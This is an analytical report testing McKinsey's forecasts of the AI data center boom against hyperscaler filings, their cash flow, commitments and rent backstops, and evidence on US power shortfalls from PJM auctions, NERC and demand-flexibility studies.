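McKinsey saw "no sign of an imminent technological plateau" in July, and later events have supported this view. Google released a new flagship model, Gemini 4 Carbon, in late October. *谷歌Gemini 4 Carbon深夜屠榜！新季度云收入大涨103%，订单堆到3.7万亿* (王, 2026) reports that Google built the model for agents that run continuously and improved its coding and scientific work. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 percent by September.

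The shift toward agents probably matters more for data centers than the test scores do, because an agent may work for hours on a request and generate far more tokens than a chatbot would. McKinsey's survey shows that large companies are adopting agents quickly.

But better models don't automatically bring more paying customers. Models improved enormously between the 2025 and 2026 surveys, but the share of organizations reporting an effect on profit didn't rise. Survey co-author Tara Balakrishnan writes that the limiting factor is increasingly an organization's "ability to absorb change". If she is right, technical progress could continue while revenue arrived several years later than the builders had planned, and they would still have overbuilt.

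AI developers could also choose to slow progress. In November 2026, OpenAI's leaders proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Such limits would mainly reduce the computing needed for training. Customers could still increase their use of existing models, so the effect on data centers would depend on how much of their capacity goes to training.

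## Can the companies afford what they are building?

Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft can probably afford their data centers, but three of them now spend more cash than their businesses bring in. McKinsey says the hyperscalers raised capital spending about 50 percent a year from 2022 to 2026 "while maintaining strong margins and cash flow". Their margins are still strong, but their free cash flow (cash from operations less capital spending) has shrunk by 70 percent in a year.

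The four companies' capital spending was just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent from a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), an angel investor's quarterly tally. They plan to spend a total of $720 to $740 billion in 2026.

| Company | Capital spending, Q3 2026 | Plan for 2026, as of January | Plan for 2026, as of October | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 |
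|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | $200 billion | $220 billion | negative |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | –$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | positive |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | –$2.1 billion |

The four companies' combined free cash flow fell to $62.4 billion in the 12 months to September, from $209.1 billion a year earlier. Most of the drop came after June, when the 12-month total was still $150.6 billion.

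The companies' own accounts support these totals. Amazon (2026) reports that its free cash flow over 12 months fell from $14.8 billion to minus $42.4 billion. Rijo (2026) reports that Alphabet's fell 73 percent to $19.7 billion. Amazon and Alphabet account for about three-quarters of the combined fall. Meta and Microsoft together must still have had about $85 billion in free cash flow, down from about $121 billion.

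McKinsey's claim about cash flow was already questionable when it appeared on July 31. By then, Alphabet had reported that its free cash flow turned negative in the second quarter.

### Why profits look better than cash

Amazon's operating margin of 13.9 percent in the third quarter was its highest ever. Alphabet's margin was about 32 percent. Meta (2026) reports that its margin halved to 20 percent, but the main cause was a $9.9 billion charge for a legal settlement over teenagers' mental health. Without that charge, the margin would have been about 35 percent.

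Profit and cash flow differ because of depreciation. A company that buys a server for $60,000 pays the cash at once, but if it expects the server to last six years, it subtracts only $10,000 a year from profit, starting when the server is in use. A company that is expanding quickly therefore reports profits that don't yet reflect much of what it has spent.

Alphabet shows how large this delay can be. Its depreciation in the third quarter was $8.4 billion, about a sixth of its capital spending. *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026) reports that the company also had $145.3 billion of assets not yet in service, up from $78.6 billion at the start of the year. If those assets are split between servers and buildings as Alphabet's recent spending was, they will raise annual depreciation by about $18 billion, more than half its current level. Today's strong margins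 are therefore weak evidence that the new data centers will pay for themselves.

Alphabet's cash shortfall in the third quarter also reflects a $5.2 billion European antitrust fine and $3.2 billion spent on inventory, most likely for the AI systems it sells to customers. Without those two items, its free cash flow would have been close to zero. But Alphabet must spend $63 to $73 billion in the fourth quarter to meet its plan for the year. Even without another fine or more inventory, that would leave a shortfall of $12 to $22 billion unless its operations bring in more cash.

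Advertising provides most of the cash for this spending. *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026) reports that growth in Google Search revenue slowed from 19 percent in the first quarter to 17 percent in the second and 12 percent in the third. Some investors fear that AI is taking users away from search. If they are right, Alphabet's AI products could be weakening the business that pays for its data centers. The company's shares fell almost 13 percent the day after it reported these results, their worst day ever, even though cloud revenue had doubled.

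### Borrowing to build

Alphabet has covered the gap by borrowing and selling shares. Its long-term debt more than doubled in six months, from $46.5 billion to $98.2 billion, according to its second-quarter filing (Alphabet, 2026). In the third quarter it sold another $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares, and it bought back no stock.

Alphabet can easily carry its debt. Interest cost $1.3 billion in the second quarter, while its operations earned $40.6 billion in the third. It also has plenty of time to repay if AI revenue arrives late, because the $20 billion of dollar notes it sold in early 2026 have an average maturity of 15 years, and some of its sterling notes don't mature until 2126. However, it will still be paying for servers years after scrapping them.

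Meta may need to raise much more outside money, potentially hundreds of billions of dollars over several years, according to a company filing described in EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Negative $2.12 Billion Free Cash Flow as AI Spending Rises* (2026). Meta plans to create a class of non-voting shares in January 2027. These would help fund investment while leaving the existing voting structure intact, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Existing shareholders would own a smaller part of the company, but Mark Zuckerberg would keep control.

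The companies will probably need more outside money in 2027. *Meta's revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that analysts expect spending on technology infrastructure to rise from $790 billion in 2026 to $1.2 trillion. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies alone are likely to spend $1 trillion. Their operations brought in roughly $700 billion in cash over the past 12 months, judging by their free cash flow and capital spending. If that grew by 20 percent, to $840 billion, they would still be $160 billion short, before paying any dividends.

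The hyperscalers could probably raise that much. Alphabet alone sold about $80 billion of notes in the first nine months of 2026. But they are moving from paying for construction out of their own earnings toward relying on lenders and shareholders, which makes them more vulnerable to a bad year in the markets. McKinsey's description of them doesn't reflect that shift.

### Commitments that capital spending leaves out

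Capital spending covers what a company has already bought but leaves out most of what it has promised to buy or rent later. Alphabet's promises are now several times larger than a year of its capital spending. Its third-quarter filing lists $924.4 billion of purchase commitments, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*. The June figure was $707.0 billion.

Most of this money is for long-term supply agreements, which reserve factories' future output of chips and other equipment. Alphabet expects these to run through 2030. The rest includes content licenses and energy contracts, some of which last until 2054. The energy contracts generally contain take-or-pay terms, so Alphabet must pay for a minimum amount of energy even if it doesn't use it all.

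Alphabet also has $152 billion of other obligations. Leases that have not yet begun account for $130.5 billion of that, up from $85.2 billion in June. These leases are mostly for data centers and energy infrastructure, start between 2026 and 2031, and last one to 26 years. Until a lease begins, its future payments don't appear as debt on Alphabet's balance sheet.

These commitments add up to about $1.08 trillion. *Alphabet's purchase commitments surge past US$800 billion amid AI infrastructure expansion* (Chang, 2026) gives a total of $811 billion for the end of June. If the two totals cover the same kinds of commitments, Alphabet added about $265 billion in three months, five times its capital spending in that period.

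Much of the $924 billion in commitments will become capital spending when the equipment arrives, so adding it all to forecasts of Alphabet's capital spending would count that money twice. Spread evenly to the end of 2030, the commitments average about $217 billion a year, slightly more than Alphabet plans to spend on capital projects in 2026. The annual figure for its own data centers is lower, because some of the equipment will go into systems that Alphabet sells and some of the energy contracts run well past 2030. A company would normally protect its cash by building less if demand weakened, but Alphabet has given up much of its freedom to do that before 2030.

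### What $730 billion costs each year

The four companies' spending in 2026 will reduce their profits for years. The table gives a rough estimate of the reduction, applying Alphabet's split of its technical infrastructure spending to $730 billion, the midpoint of the four companies' plans. Alphabet spends about 65 percent on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to last six years, and 35 percent on data centers, which last seven to 40 years. The table uses 20 years for all buildings. It also includes an estimate for servers that last four years, the lifetime McKinsey's 2025 cost model uses for AI chips.

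| Annual cost or revenue | Servers last six years | Servers last four years |
|---|---|---|
| Depreciation of servers ($474.5 billion) | $79 billion | $119 billion |
| Depreciation of buildings ($255.5 billion) | $13 billion | $13 billion |
| Total depreciation | $92 billion | $131 billion |
| Revenue needed to cover depreciation | $153 billion | $219 billion |
| Revenue needed to also earn 8 percent | $214 billion | $282 billion |

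The revenue figures assume that 40 cents of every dollar goes to electricity, staff and other running costs, leaving 60 cents for the equipment and buildings. The last row adds a return of 8 percent a year, because only getting their money back would be a poor result for investors. The companies would need this revenue every year until the servers wear out, on top of what they already earn. Their purchases in 2027 would need to bring in additional revenue.

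The example simplifies a lot. It treats all of the spending as AI infrastructure, though Amazon's total includes robots and satellites. It applies Alphabet's split to all four companies, and it makes no allowance for land, which doesn't wear out, or for the resale value of old servers. Depreciation will also start later than the example implies, because many of the assets won't enter service until 2027 or later.

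Recent cloud growth is good evidence that these revenues are realistic. The annualized revenue of Amazon's cloud business (AWS), Google Cloud and Azure rose by about $157 billion over the past year. Analysts put spending on technology infrastructure in 2025 at $404 billion, so each dollar spent was followed by about 39 cents of new annual revenue. At the same rate, $730 billion would bring in about $284 billion, just enough to cover even the most demanding case in the table. The evidence is stronger because some of the 2025 spending went to Meta's and Google's own services rather than the cloud.

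However, the same rate may not hold when spending nearly doubles. Google's equipment sales bring in revenue only once, and much of the cloud companies' future revenue depends on OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How long do the chips last?

In *Tracking Trillions*, a study from the investment bank Goldman Sachs, Lee and Greenbaum (2026) identify the life of AI chips as the assumption that most affects estimates of the construction boom's cost. They give a typical range of four to six years. The choice between four and six years changes annual depreciation by about $40 billion.

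A chip can become unprofitable to run long before it breaks. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, releases a new design every year, and each one does far more computing for the money. If a new chip does the same work with much less electricity, the owner of an old one may have to rent it out so cheaply that the income barely covers its power bill. A company that spread the cost of its servers over six years but stopped using them after four would have overstated its profits in each of those four years, and would then have to write off the remaining third of the cost at once.

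So far, rental prices support the longer estimate. Lee and Greenbaum report that older Nvidia chips, the A100 and H100, still rent for enough to suggest that they stay useful for five to six years or more. They can do work that doesn't need the newest hardware, such as answering simpler requests. But Lee and Greenbaum acknowledge that the high rents may just reflect the current shortage of computing. Old chips are valuable when customers can't get new ones, and overbuilding would end that shortage.

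The buildings may not last as long as the example assumes, either. According to Lee and Greenbaum, some data centers designed less than two years ago may not have enough power and cooling for the next generation of chips. If the buildings in the example lasted only ten years, annual depreciation would rise by another $13 billion, much less than the increase from a short chip life. But if buildings can become outdated that quickly, an empty data center can't necessarily wait for new tenants.

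### How Alphabet guarantees other companies' rent

Hyperscalers also support data centers they don't own. Suppose a developer wants to borrow $1 billion to build a data center for a young AI company. The lender doubts that the AI company will survive long enough to pay 15 years of rent. Alphabet then signs a backstop, a promise to pay the rent if the tenant stops. In some deals it also promises to pay for electricity. The lender can rely on Alphabet's credit instead of the tenant's, so it charges less interest or makes a loan it would otherwise have refused.

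Alphabet pays nothing unless the tenant defaults. If that happens, it can use the space or rent it to someone else. The building and the developer's loan stay off Alphabet's balance sheet because Alphabet has concluded that it doesn't direct the activities that matter most to the finances of the entities involved. It accounts for the guarantee as a credit derivative, a contract whose value depends on whether someone else pays.

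Alphabet had signed $48.0 billion of data center backstops by the end of September, up from $16.9 billion nine months earlier, and had promised another $27.7 billion. It has also given $22.8 billion of other guarantees, mainly to help energy suppliers order power equipment with long delivery times. Together, these commitments total $98.5 billion.

One of the companies involved is Crux AI, a computing venture between Alphabet and the investment firm Blackstone. Alphabet has three separate interests in it:

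- It is a part owner, with a minority stake.
- It is a supplier. Crux AI has signed a $16.8 billion contract that Alphabet includes in its revenue backlog.
- It will be a guarantor. Alphabet has promised $10 billion of backstops for Crux AI, more than a third of all the data center backstops that it has promised but not yet signed.

If Crux AI finds enough customers, Alphabet gains as an owner and a supplier, and the guarantees cost it nothing. If Crux AI doesn't, Alphabet's stake loses value, and Alphabet may not collect the $16.8 billion and may have to pay the rent. The contract is only 3 percent of Alphabet's backlog, so Crux AI couldn't seriously hurt Alphabet by itself. But the arrangement lets Alphabet report future revenue from a company whose borrowing costs may depend on Alphabet's guarantee.

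Alphabet can also afford the $48 billion. The backstops run for up to 15 years and shrink as tenants pay their rent, so even if every tenant defaulted, Alphabet would probably owe only a few billion dollars a year. But many tenants would default together only if demand for AI computing had fallen, and Alphabet would then be taking over data centers when it already had too many of its own.

Meta uses a different structure for large projects in Louisiana and Texas. It owns 20 percent of them and has agreed to pay 20 percent of the expected $41 billion cost, or about $8.2 billion. Outside investors own the rest. Meta will rent the data centers, starting in 2028 in Texas and 2029 in Louisiana. This reduces the money Meta has to put up for construction, but it must pay the other owners back through rent. To recover their $32.8 billion over 20 years with an 8 percent return, they would need about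 $3.3 billion a year from the rent.

### Builders that depend on debt

McKinsey is right to separate the hyperscalers from companies that are borrowing heavily to expand, because debt can turn a disappointing investment into a bankruptcy.

Suppose a neocloud buys $1 billion of AI chips with $200 million of its own money and an $800 million loan at 9 percent interest. Repaying the loan over five years costs about $206 million a year. If the chips earn $350 million a year in rent and cost $100 million to run, the neocloud has $44 million left after paying the lender. If rent then falls by 20 percent to $280 million, it has $180 million after running costs, which is too little to cover its loan payments. A hyperscaler that had bought the same chips with its own cash would lose money on them, recovering only $900 million over five years, but it would have no trouble paying its bills.

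Delays also hurt the two groups differently. Microsoft cut its 2026 spending plan by $5 billion in October because outside companies were late in delivering data center capacity. This postponed an expense for Microsoft, but a developer that has borrowed to build may have to pay interest for months before it receives any rent. Lee and Greenbaum warn that if enough projects stall, investors may begin to doubt the demand for AI and stop funding new ones. In May, they thought the industry was still closer to ordinary delays than to that outcome, but that it had little room for error.

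Oracle is harder to classify. It is a large, established software company, but its data center business relies much more on a single customer, OpenAI, than Amazon's or Microsoft's does. It also has no advertising or retail business to cover a loss.

The backstops connect the hyperscalers to these weaker companies, although McKinsey treats the hyperscalers as a separate, strong core. Alphabet's guarantees nearly tripled in nine months, presumably because lenders wanted more security than the tenants could offer. The guarantees shift some of the weaker builders' risk to the hyperscalers. They also let developers build data centers that lenders might have rejected based on the tenant alone.

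### Is the capacity already sold?

The companies say customers are already waiting for what they are building. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that Amazon installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers are "gobbling it up" (D'Innocenzio, 2026, *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*). Microsoft also reports that demand exceeds supply.

This is a good answer to the concern that today's data centers are standing idle, but it is less convincing for those that will open in 2028. Alphabet's customers have signed contracts worth $567.7 billion, about $357 billion less than Alphabet has promised its own suppliers. Some of what it is buying is for Search and YouTube, so the gap isn't all speculative, but Alphabet can't have already sold all of its future capacity.

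The reply hardly applies to Meta. Advertising brought in $63.1 billion of its $64.6 billion of revenue in the third quarter, so few outside customers have committed to pay for its data centers. Its advertising revenue grew 26 percent over the year, and AI may have contributed. But Meta told investors that Muse, its new AI product, is very expensive to run. It expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, which it says will make the product profitable once revenue is large enough. Meta's $135 to $145 billion of spending this year therefore depends much more on its own forecasts than on signed contracts.

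Amazon has the most detailed case. Jassy expects AWS to grow more than 40 percent in both 2027 and 2028, which would raise its annualized revenue from $184 billion to about $360 billion. If AWS kept its current operating margin of 39 percent, it would earn about $68 billion more a year. That would more than cover Amazon's $42.4 billion cash shortfall if capital spending stayed level, but Jassy expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027. If AWS grew 20 percent a year instead, the extra profit would be only about $31 billion, and Amazon would still need outside money or a smaller building program.

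## Will the United States be short of power by 2030?

Parts of the country will probably be short of power by 2030, especially the mid-Atlantic. PJM, the region's grid operator, has twice failed to buy as much capacity as it wanted, though lower data center forecasts may since have removed most of the latest gap. McKinsey's predicted national shortfall of 30 to 55 GW is much less certain, because plausible changes to its assumptions could erase it or double it. The most important assumptions are how many old plants close and how much demand grows outside data centers.

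### The sum behind the shortfall

McKinsey's national balance has four inputs. Dispatchable plants are those that operators can turn up on demand, such as gas and coal plants.

| Item | GW |
|---|---|
| Spare dispatchable capacity today | about 40 |
| New capacity that companies have committed to build | about 100 |
| Coal and steam-gas plants expected to retire | –50 to –75 |
| Capacity available for new demand | 65 to 90 |
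| New demand by 2030 | about 120 |
| Shortfall | 30 to 55 |

The shortfall disappears if new demand is 90 GW (25 percent below McKinsey's forecast) and 50 GW of plants retire, or if new demand is 65 GW (46 percent below) and 75 GW retire. Demand could be that low in either case without AI failing. If all the growth in McKinsey's forecast came a year late, new demand would be about 84 GW, which is low enough for the first case.

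The next table shows how the result changes with demand and retirements. The last row uses the 166 GW of growth in peak demand that utilities expect from all their customers.

| New demand by 2030 | No plants retire | 50 GW retire | 75 GW retire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84 GW (all growth a year late) | 56 GW spare | 6 GW spare | 19 GW short |
| 102 GW (half of it a year late) | 38 GW spare | 12 GW short | 37 GW short |
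| 120 GW (McKinsey) | 20 GW spare | 30 GW short | 55 GW short |
| 160 GW (data centers are 75% of growth) | 20 GW short | 70 GW short | 95 GW short |
| 166 GW (utilities' forecast) | 26 GW short | 76 GW short | 101 GW short |

The 160 GW row matters because McKinsey uses 120 GW both for new data centers and for all growth in demand. If 120 GW is the total and data centers account for 75 percent of growth, they would add only 90 GW. If it covers data centers alone, the balance leaves out demand from new factories, electric cars and heat pumps. The second reading is more likely, since McKinsey ties the 120 GW directly to 84 GW of new IT load. In that case, the shortfall is too small by McKinsey's own logic and could be 70 to 95 GW.

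McKinsey's supply estimate also has problems. It describes the spare 40 GW as capacity above "the steady load", which can't mean average use. The country uses about 495 GW on average and about 830 GW at its peak, so the capacity needed to meet the peak exceeds average use by more than 300 GW. The 40 GW is presumably what is left when demand is near its peak, perhaps after some allowance for reserves. But new demand needs reserves too. At PJM's current target of 20 percent, 120 GW of new demand would require another 24 GW of plants, unless McKinsey has already included them.

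It's also unclear how much of the committed 100 GW will be available when demand is highest. Most of the capacity that North American developers plan to add in the next five years is solar and batteries, according to NERC's *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (2026), the official review of whether the continent will have enough power. Solar farms generate nothing on a winter evening, and batteries run down in a few hours. If McKinsey counted these projects at their maximum output, 100 GW of them could not meet 100 GW of new demand that runs day and night.

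### If old plants stay open

Plant retirements are the easiest part of the calculation to change. At McKinsey's level of demand, the shortfall closes if only 20 GW of plants retire. That would require owners to postpone 30 of the 50 GW of retirements in McKinsey's low case, or 55 of the 75 GW in its high case.

McKinsey reports that utilities are extending the lives of coal and gas plants and reopening retired ones, but considers this "likely insufficient". It does not say how much capacity this has saved. Its estimate of retirements rests partly on plants passing 65 years of age, which makes closure more likely but does not require it. A coal plant that was losing money in 2020 may now be profitable, particularly where the grid operator pays for capacity.

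Some retirements also remove less capacity than they appear to. Coal capacity in PJM's latest auction fell by 2.9 GW, partly because some coal units switched to natural gas (PJM, 2026). A count of coal retirements would include these units even though they can still supply power.

Old plants break down more often than new ones, and an owner may need to replace a boiler or install pollution controls to keep one open for another five years. They also emit more carbon dioxide than the wind and solar farms that hyperscalers have promised to buy from. But most already have a grid connection and a fuel supply, which might take years to obtain for a new plant.

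### Where the gaps fall

To locate the shortages, McKinsey built a "tightness" measure for each state. It combines the state's spare capacity, planned additions minus retirements, and expected growth in demand. For example, a state with 3 GW to spare and 4 GW of net additions would be 5 GW short if demand grew by 12 GW.

McKinsey expects growth to concentrate in places such as northern Virginia, Phoenix, Louisiana and parts of Texas. Developers like these places for their land, favorable taxes and easy permitting, but many already have too few power plants and lines. Mid-Atlantic and Gulf states, and some in the Midwest, have nearly used up their spare capacity.

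State-level figures can overstate shortages, however, because electricity markets often cross state borders. PJM runs plants in Pennsylvania and Virginia as one system, so Virginia can be short of plants without being short of power. The national total can understate shortages, because it offsets one state's shortage with another's surplus. If one state is 20 GW short and another has 10 GW to spare, the total is 10 GW short, but the first state still lacks 20 GW unless transmission lines connect them. The regional shortages could therefore add up to more than McKinsey's national figure.

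### What PJM's auctions show

PJM's capacity auction is the best test of whether supply is keeping up, because it buys capacity in advance. Power plant owners offer to be available during a future delivery year, which runs from June to May. PJM accepts the cheapest offers until it has enough capacity or runs out of offers, and it pays every winner the same price. It counts only part of each plant's full output, based on how reliably the plant runs when the grid is under most strain.

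The table comes from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The reserve margin is the amount by which plants' full capacity exceeds forecast peak demand.

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Value of capacity bought | Reserve margin | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | $2.2 billion | 20.4% | 17.7% |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $14.7 billion | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $16.1 billion | 18.9% | 18.6% |
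| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $16.4 billion | 14.9% | 20.0% |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $16.4 billion | 14.7% | 20.0% |

At $325, a plant credited with 1,000 megawatts earns about $119 million a year just for being available, 11 times what it would have earned at the 2024/25 price. Customers will pay less than the $16.4 billion, because some utilities own plants or have separate contracts that protect them from the auction price.

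PJM's latest auction, in July 2026, fell 6.8 GW short of its requirement, after a 6.5 GW shortfall in the previous auction. These were the first two auctions in which the whole region fell short. PJM points out that this doesn't necessarily mean blackouts. The requirement is meant to limit shortages to one event in ten years, and a smaller reserve raises the risk.

If McKinsey's 40 GW of spare capacity already allows for reserves, a shortfall of 30 to 55 GW would be about 3 to 6 percent of a national peak of 950 GW. PJM's reserve margin is already 5.3 percentage points below target. The whole country would then have the problem PJM has now, which is serious but does not mean blackouts every summer evening.

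High prices have so far attracted very little new supply. In the July auction, PJM bought only 0.5 GW from new plants and upgrades to existing ones. PJM and the region's governors had agreed to cap the price, but PJM also simulated the auction without the cap. The price would have risen to about $555 and the value of the capacity to $29.7 billion, yet PJM would have bought only 0.08 GW more. The simulation used the same offers, so it can't show how many plants a higher price would attract over time. PJM held the auction only 23 months before the delivery year, which is too little time to plan and build a large gas plant.

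The size of the shortfall also depends on how PJM calculates it. PJM's requirement rose by 3.6 GW between the last two auctions, but higher forecast demand accounts for only about 1.3 GW of that. Most of the rest comes from a change in the factor PJM uses to convert peak demand into the capacity it needs. PJM also counted 5.6 GW more gas capacity in the latest auction than in the previous one, largely because it gave gas plants more credit. Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026) argue in *Full of Cold Air* that errors in PJM's reserve model cost its customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells its own model of the grid.

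### A shortfall that may have mostly vanished

PJM's forecast of data center demand has changed faster than its supply. In January 2026, PJM cut its forecast for summer 2027 by 4.4 GW, according to the R Street Institute's *A Tale of Two Electricity Forecasts*. The cut equaled two-thirds of the shortfall in the auction held a month earlier, though that auction was mainly about meeting winter demand.

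Something similar may be happening to the July shortfall. PJM plans a "backstop" purchase of capacity to fill it, with contracts of up to 15 years, and aims to open bidding on March 1, 2027. It will first recalculate how much it needs, according to *PJM Files Amended Reliability Backstop Proposal* (PJM Inside Lines, 2026). *PJM's revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reports that Jefferies analysts think the purchase could be as small as 0.63 GW instead of 6.8 GW, because utilities have lowered their forecasts for large customers.

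A 91 percent cut within months is strong evidence that the July figure depended on data centers that won't open on schedule. It is weaker evidence that the region has enough power, because a developer that can't get electricity in 2028 may delay its opening until 2030, so the shortage itself can lower the 2028 forecast. The purchase also covers a delivery year that ends in May 2029, before most of the growth McKinsey forecasts by 2030.

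The next auction, scheduled for December 2026, covers 2029/30. PJM's *2029/2030 RPM Base Residual Auction Planning Period Parameters* (2026) puts peak demand that year at about 172 GW, roughly 6 GW above the forecast used for the July auction. In August, the Maryland Office of People's Counsel asked PJM to act against excessive prices, arguing in *Base Residual Auction for 2029/2030* (2026) that stricter vetting of data centers and growing local opposition could make the next forecast significantly lower. By November, according to Howland's *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction until data centers cut from the forecast* (2026), state advocates for electricity customers and PJM's own market monitor wanted the auction delayed, warning of billions of dollars in unnecessary costs.

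Howland (2026) reports in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* that the market monitor had already attributed nearly half of the $63.6 billion in capacity charges from the last four auctions to data centers. Many of those data centers don't exist yet, so customers are paying now for demand that may not come.

If the data centers are built, there is a real danger of power shortages. A study for Pennsylvania's utility regulator found that, in its worst case, PJM should expect to cut off some customers on more than 13 days a year (DiGangi, 2026, *PJM faces 2030 reliability crisis if data center load growth continues*). The planning standard is one day in ten years.

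### Is the national assessment too pessimistic?

NERC finds that 13 of the 23 areas it assesses, which include parts of Canada and Mexico, face problems supplying enough power over the next ten years. It calls an area "high risk" if planned resources would miss reliability targets, and "elevated risk" if shortages are likely only in more extreme conditions, such as a severe cold spell. Utility Dive reports that PJM, Texas, much of the Midwest and parts of the Pacific Northwest are at high risk within five years. NERC expects summer peak demand to grow by 224 GW in ten years, much more than it previously forecast.

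Grid Strategies, which added up the utilities' forecasts, thinks NERC exaggerates. Its *Review of NERC’s 2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment* (Brooks, Goggin and Wilson, 2026), written for four environmental groups, makes three main objections.

The best reason to doubt a shortage is that NERC uses a stricter test for power plants than for data centers. It counts a future plant only if the developer has finished every grid study and signed a connection agreement, but it counts a data center that has made enough commitments to be included in a study. Brooks and colleagues use data from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory to add plants that are still under study, then remove those likely to drop out, based on past withdrawal rates. In most regions, enough plants remain to meet demand in 2030, even if no plant retirements are delayed.

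This objection applies to McKinsey too. If McKinsey's 100 GW of committed capacity leaves out plants still under study, some of those could open by 2030 and shrink the gap. But Brooks and colleagues assume that 15 percent of plants with signed agreements will also drop out. Applied to McKinsey's supply, that rate would remove 15 GW and widen the gap.

They also object that NERC counts only imports under firm contracts. Regions often share power in an emergency because bad weather rarely hits all of them equally. During Winter Storm Uri in 2021, the Midwest's grid operator imported more than 13 GW and passed 5 GW on to its neighbor. Imports can fix a shortage in one region, but the only ones that could reduce McKinsey's national shortage are those from Canada or Mexico.

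The third objection, about demand, is weaker. Brooks and colleagues test a case in which data centers add about 30 GW to peak demand, instead of the 90 GW utilities expect. They subtract one-third because chip supplies are limited and another third because data centers may run on their own power at peak times. The chip estimate, from TD Cowen in May 2024, is outdated. The arithmetic also favors their case, because if a chip shortage reduced growth to 60 GW and data centers supplied a third of that themselves, 40 GW would remain, not 30 GW. Every region has enough power plants only with this cut in demand.

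The groups that commissioned the review generally want coal plants to close, so they have an interest in a finding that the grid doesn't need them. But Brooks and colleagues agree that reserves are shrinking, and they warn that delays in connecting new plants, including wind and solar farms, could bring the shortages back.

### Would data centers cut their use at peak times?

Grids need enough power plants for the few hours each year when demand is highest, and much of that capacity sits idle the rest of the time. A data center that used less power in those hours could connect without adding to the peak. If the new data centers in McKinsey's forecast could cut their demand by 25 to 46 percent during those hours, the national shortfall would disappear.

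*Rethinking Load Growth* (2025), by Norris, Profeta and colleagues at Duke University, estimates how much demand could fit this way. It compares hourly demand on 22 large US grids with each grid's past seasonal peaks, then estimates how much constant new demand each could take if the new customers cut back whenever the total would exceed those peaks.

| Share of yearly energy use given up | Equivalent hours of full shutdown | New demand that fits |
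|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 22 | 76 GW |
| 0.5% | 44 | 98 GW |
| 1% | 88 | 126 GW |

Most of the cuts would be partial, so at the lowest level they would be spread over about 85 hours a year. These gigawatts can't be added to McKinsey's 40 GW of spare capacity, because both count existing plants with room to produce more. Replacing the 40 GW with the Duke figure of 76 GW would put McKinsey's result between a 6 GW surplus and a 19 GW shortfall. With 98 GW, there would be no shortfall.

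The Duke study is a first estimate of what power plants could supply. It leaves out transmission limits, so an area such as northern Virginia might still be unable to bring in the power. It also doesn't examine whether data centers would agree.

McKinsey thinks data center operators mostly wouldn't turn off computing to save electricity, because the computing is worth far more than the electricity it uses. A rough calculation supports this for ordinary hours. At $42 billion per gigawatt, spread over five years, a megawatt of AI capacity costs about $960 an hour whether it runs or not, so turning it off to save $50 of electricity would make no sense.

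Cutting power use during peak hours, however, is worth considering because the saving could be large. A customer in PJM that used no grid power at the peak could avoid up to about $119,000 per megawatt in yearly capacity charges, if its utility passed on the whole saving. Shutting down for 22 hours would waste only about $21,000 of AI capacity, though the lost revenue could be higher, especially while computing is scarce.

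Getting connected sooner is worth much more than the computing lost. A data center that gave up 22 hours of grid power a year for 15 years would lose about two weeks of computing in total. If this let it open one year earlier, it would gain a net 50 weeks. Its computers may not have to stop, since it could switch to batteries or generators. McKinsey acknowledges the value of connecting sooner when it predicts that companies may choose "some power" over "no power".

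Brooks and colleagues list agreements in which Google will reduce its data centers' power use at peak times in Indiana, Nebraska, Arkansas and the territory of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company. They also cite an estimate that 30 percent of data centers may install equipment that lets them adjust their power use, to get through the grid-connection queue faster.

A 2025 Texas law lets ERCOT order large customers to cut their power use before and during grid emergencies. NERC's assessment assumes that this will offset 50 GW of the 59 GW of growth in demand in Texas through 2035. That is a very large effect to expect from a new law, and the assessment makes no similar assumption for other regions. It would be safer to assume a smaller offset in Texas and some offset elsewhere.

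Elsewhere, progress has been slow. PJM pays customers who promise to cut their power use when asked, but customers offered slightly less of this in the July 2026 auction than in the previous one, even though the price was near its highest ever. PJM also proposed to cut power to large customers that hadn't brought matching new generation. In October 2026, FERC rejected most of that plan because it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*). So McKinsey is right that flexibility isn't yet common, but this is partly because the rules are unsettled, not only because data centers are unwilling.

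### Power plants at the data center

A developer can also build its own power plant. In a 2025 McKinsey survey of power industry leaders, 65 percent expected to install some on-site power. Nearly 60 percent expected to have permanent on-site generation by 2030, even after a grid connection became available. Among those planning on-site power, 64 percent expected to rely on natural gas.

McKinsey attributes these plans to "data center players", but it describes the survey's respondents as leaders of the power industry. Like McKinsey's AI survey, this survey counts respondents equally regardless of their size, so it can't show how much of the 30 to 55 GW would be covered by on-site power.

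The insurance broker Howden calculates that data centers would need up to 110 GW of off-grid power by 2030 to keep their share of grid capacity at 2025's level of about 5 percent, according to Arshad. Howden considers that unlikely. Filling McKinsey's gap would take between a quarter and half of that 110 GW.

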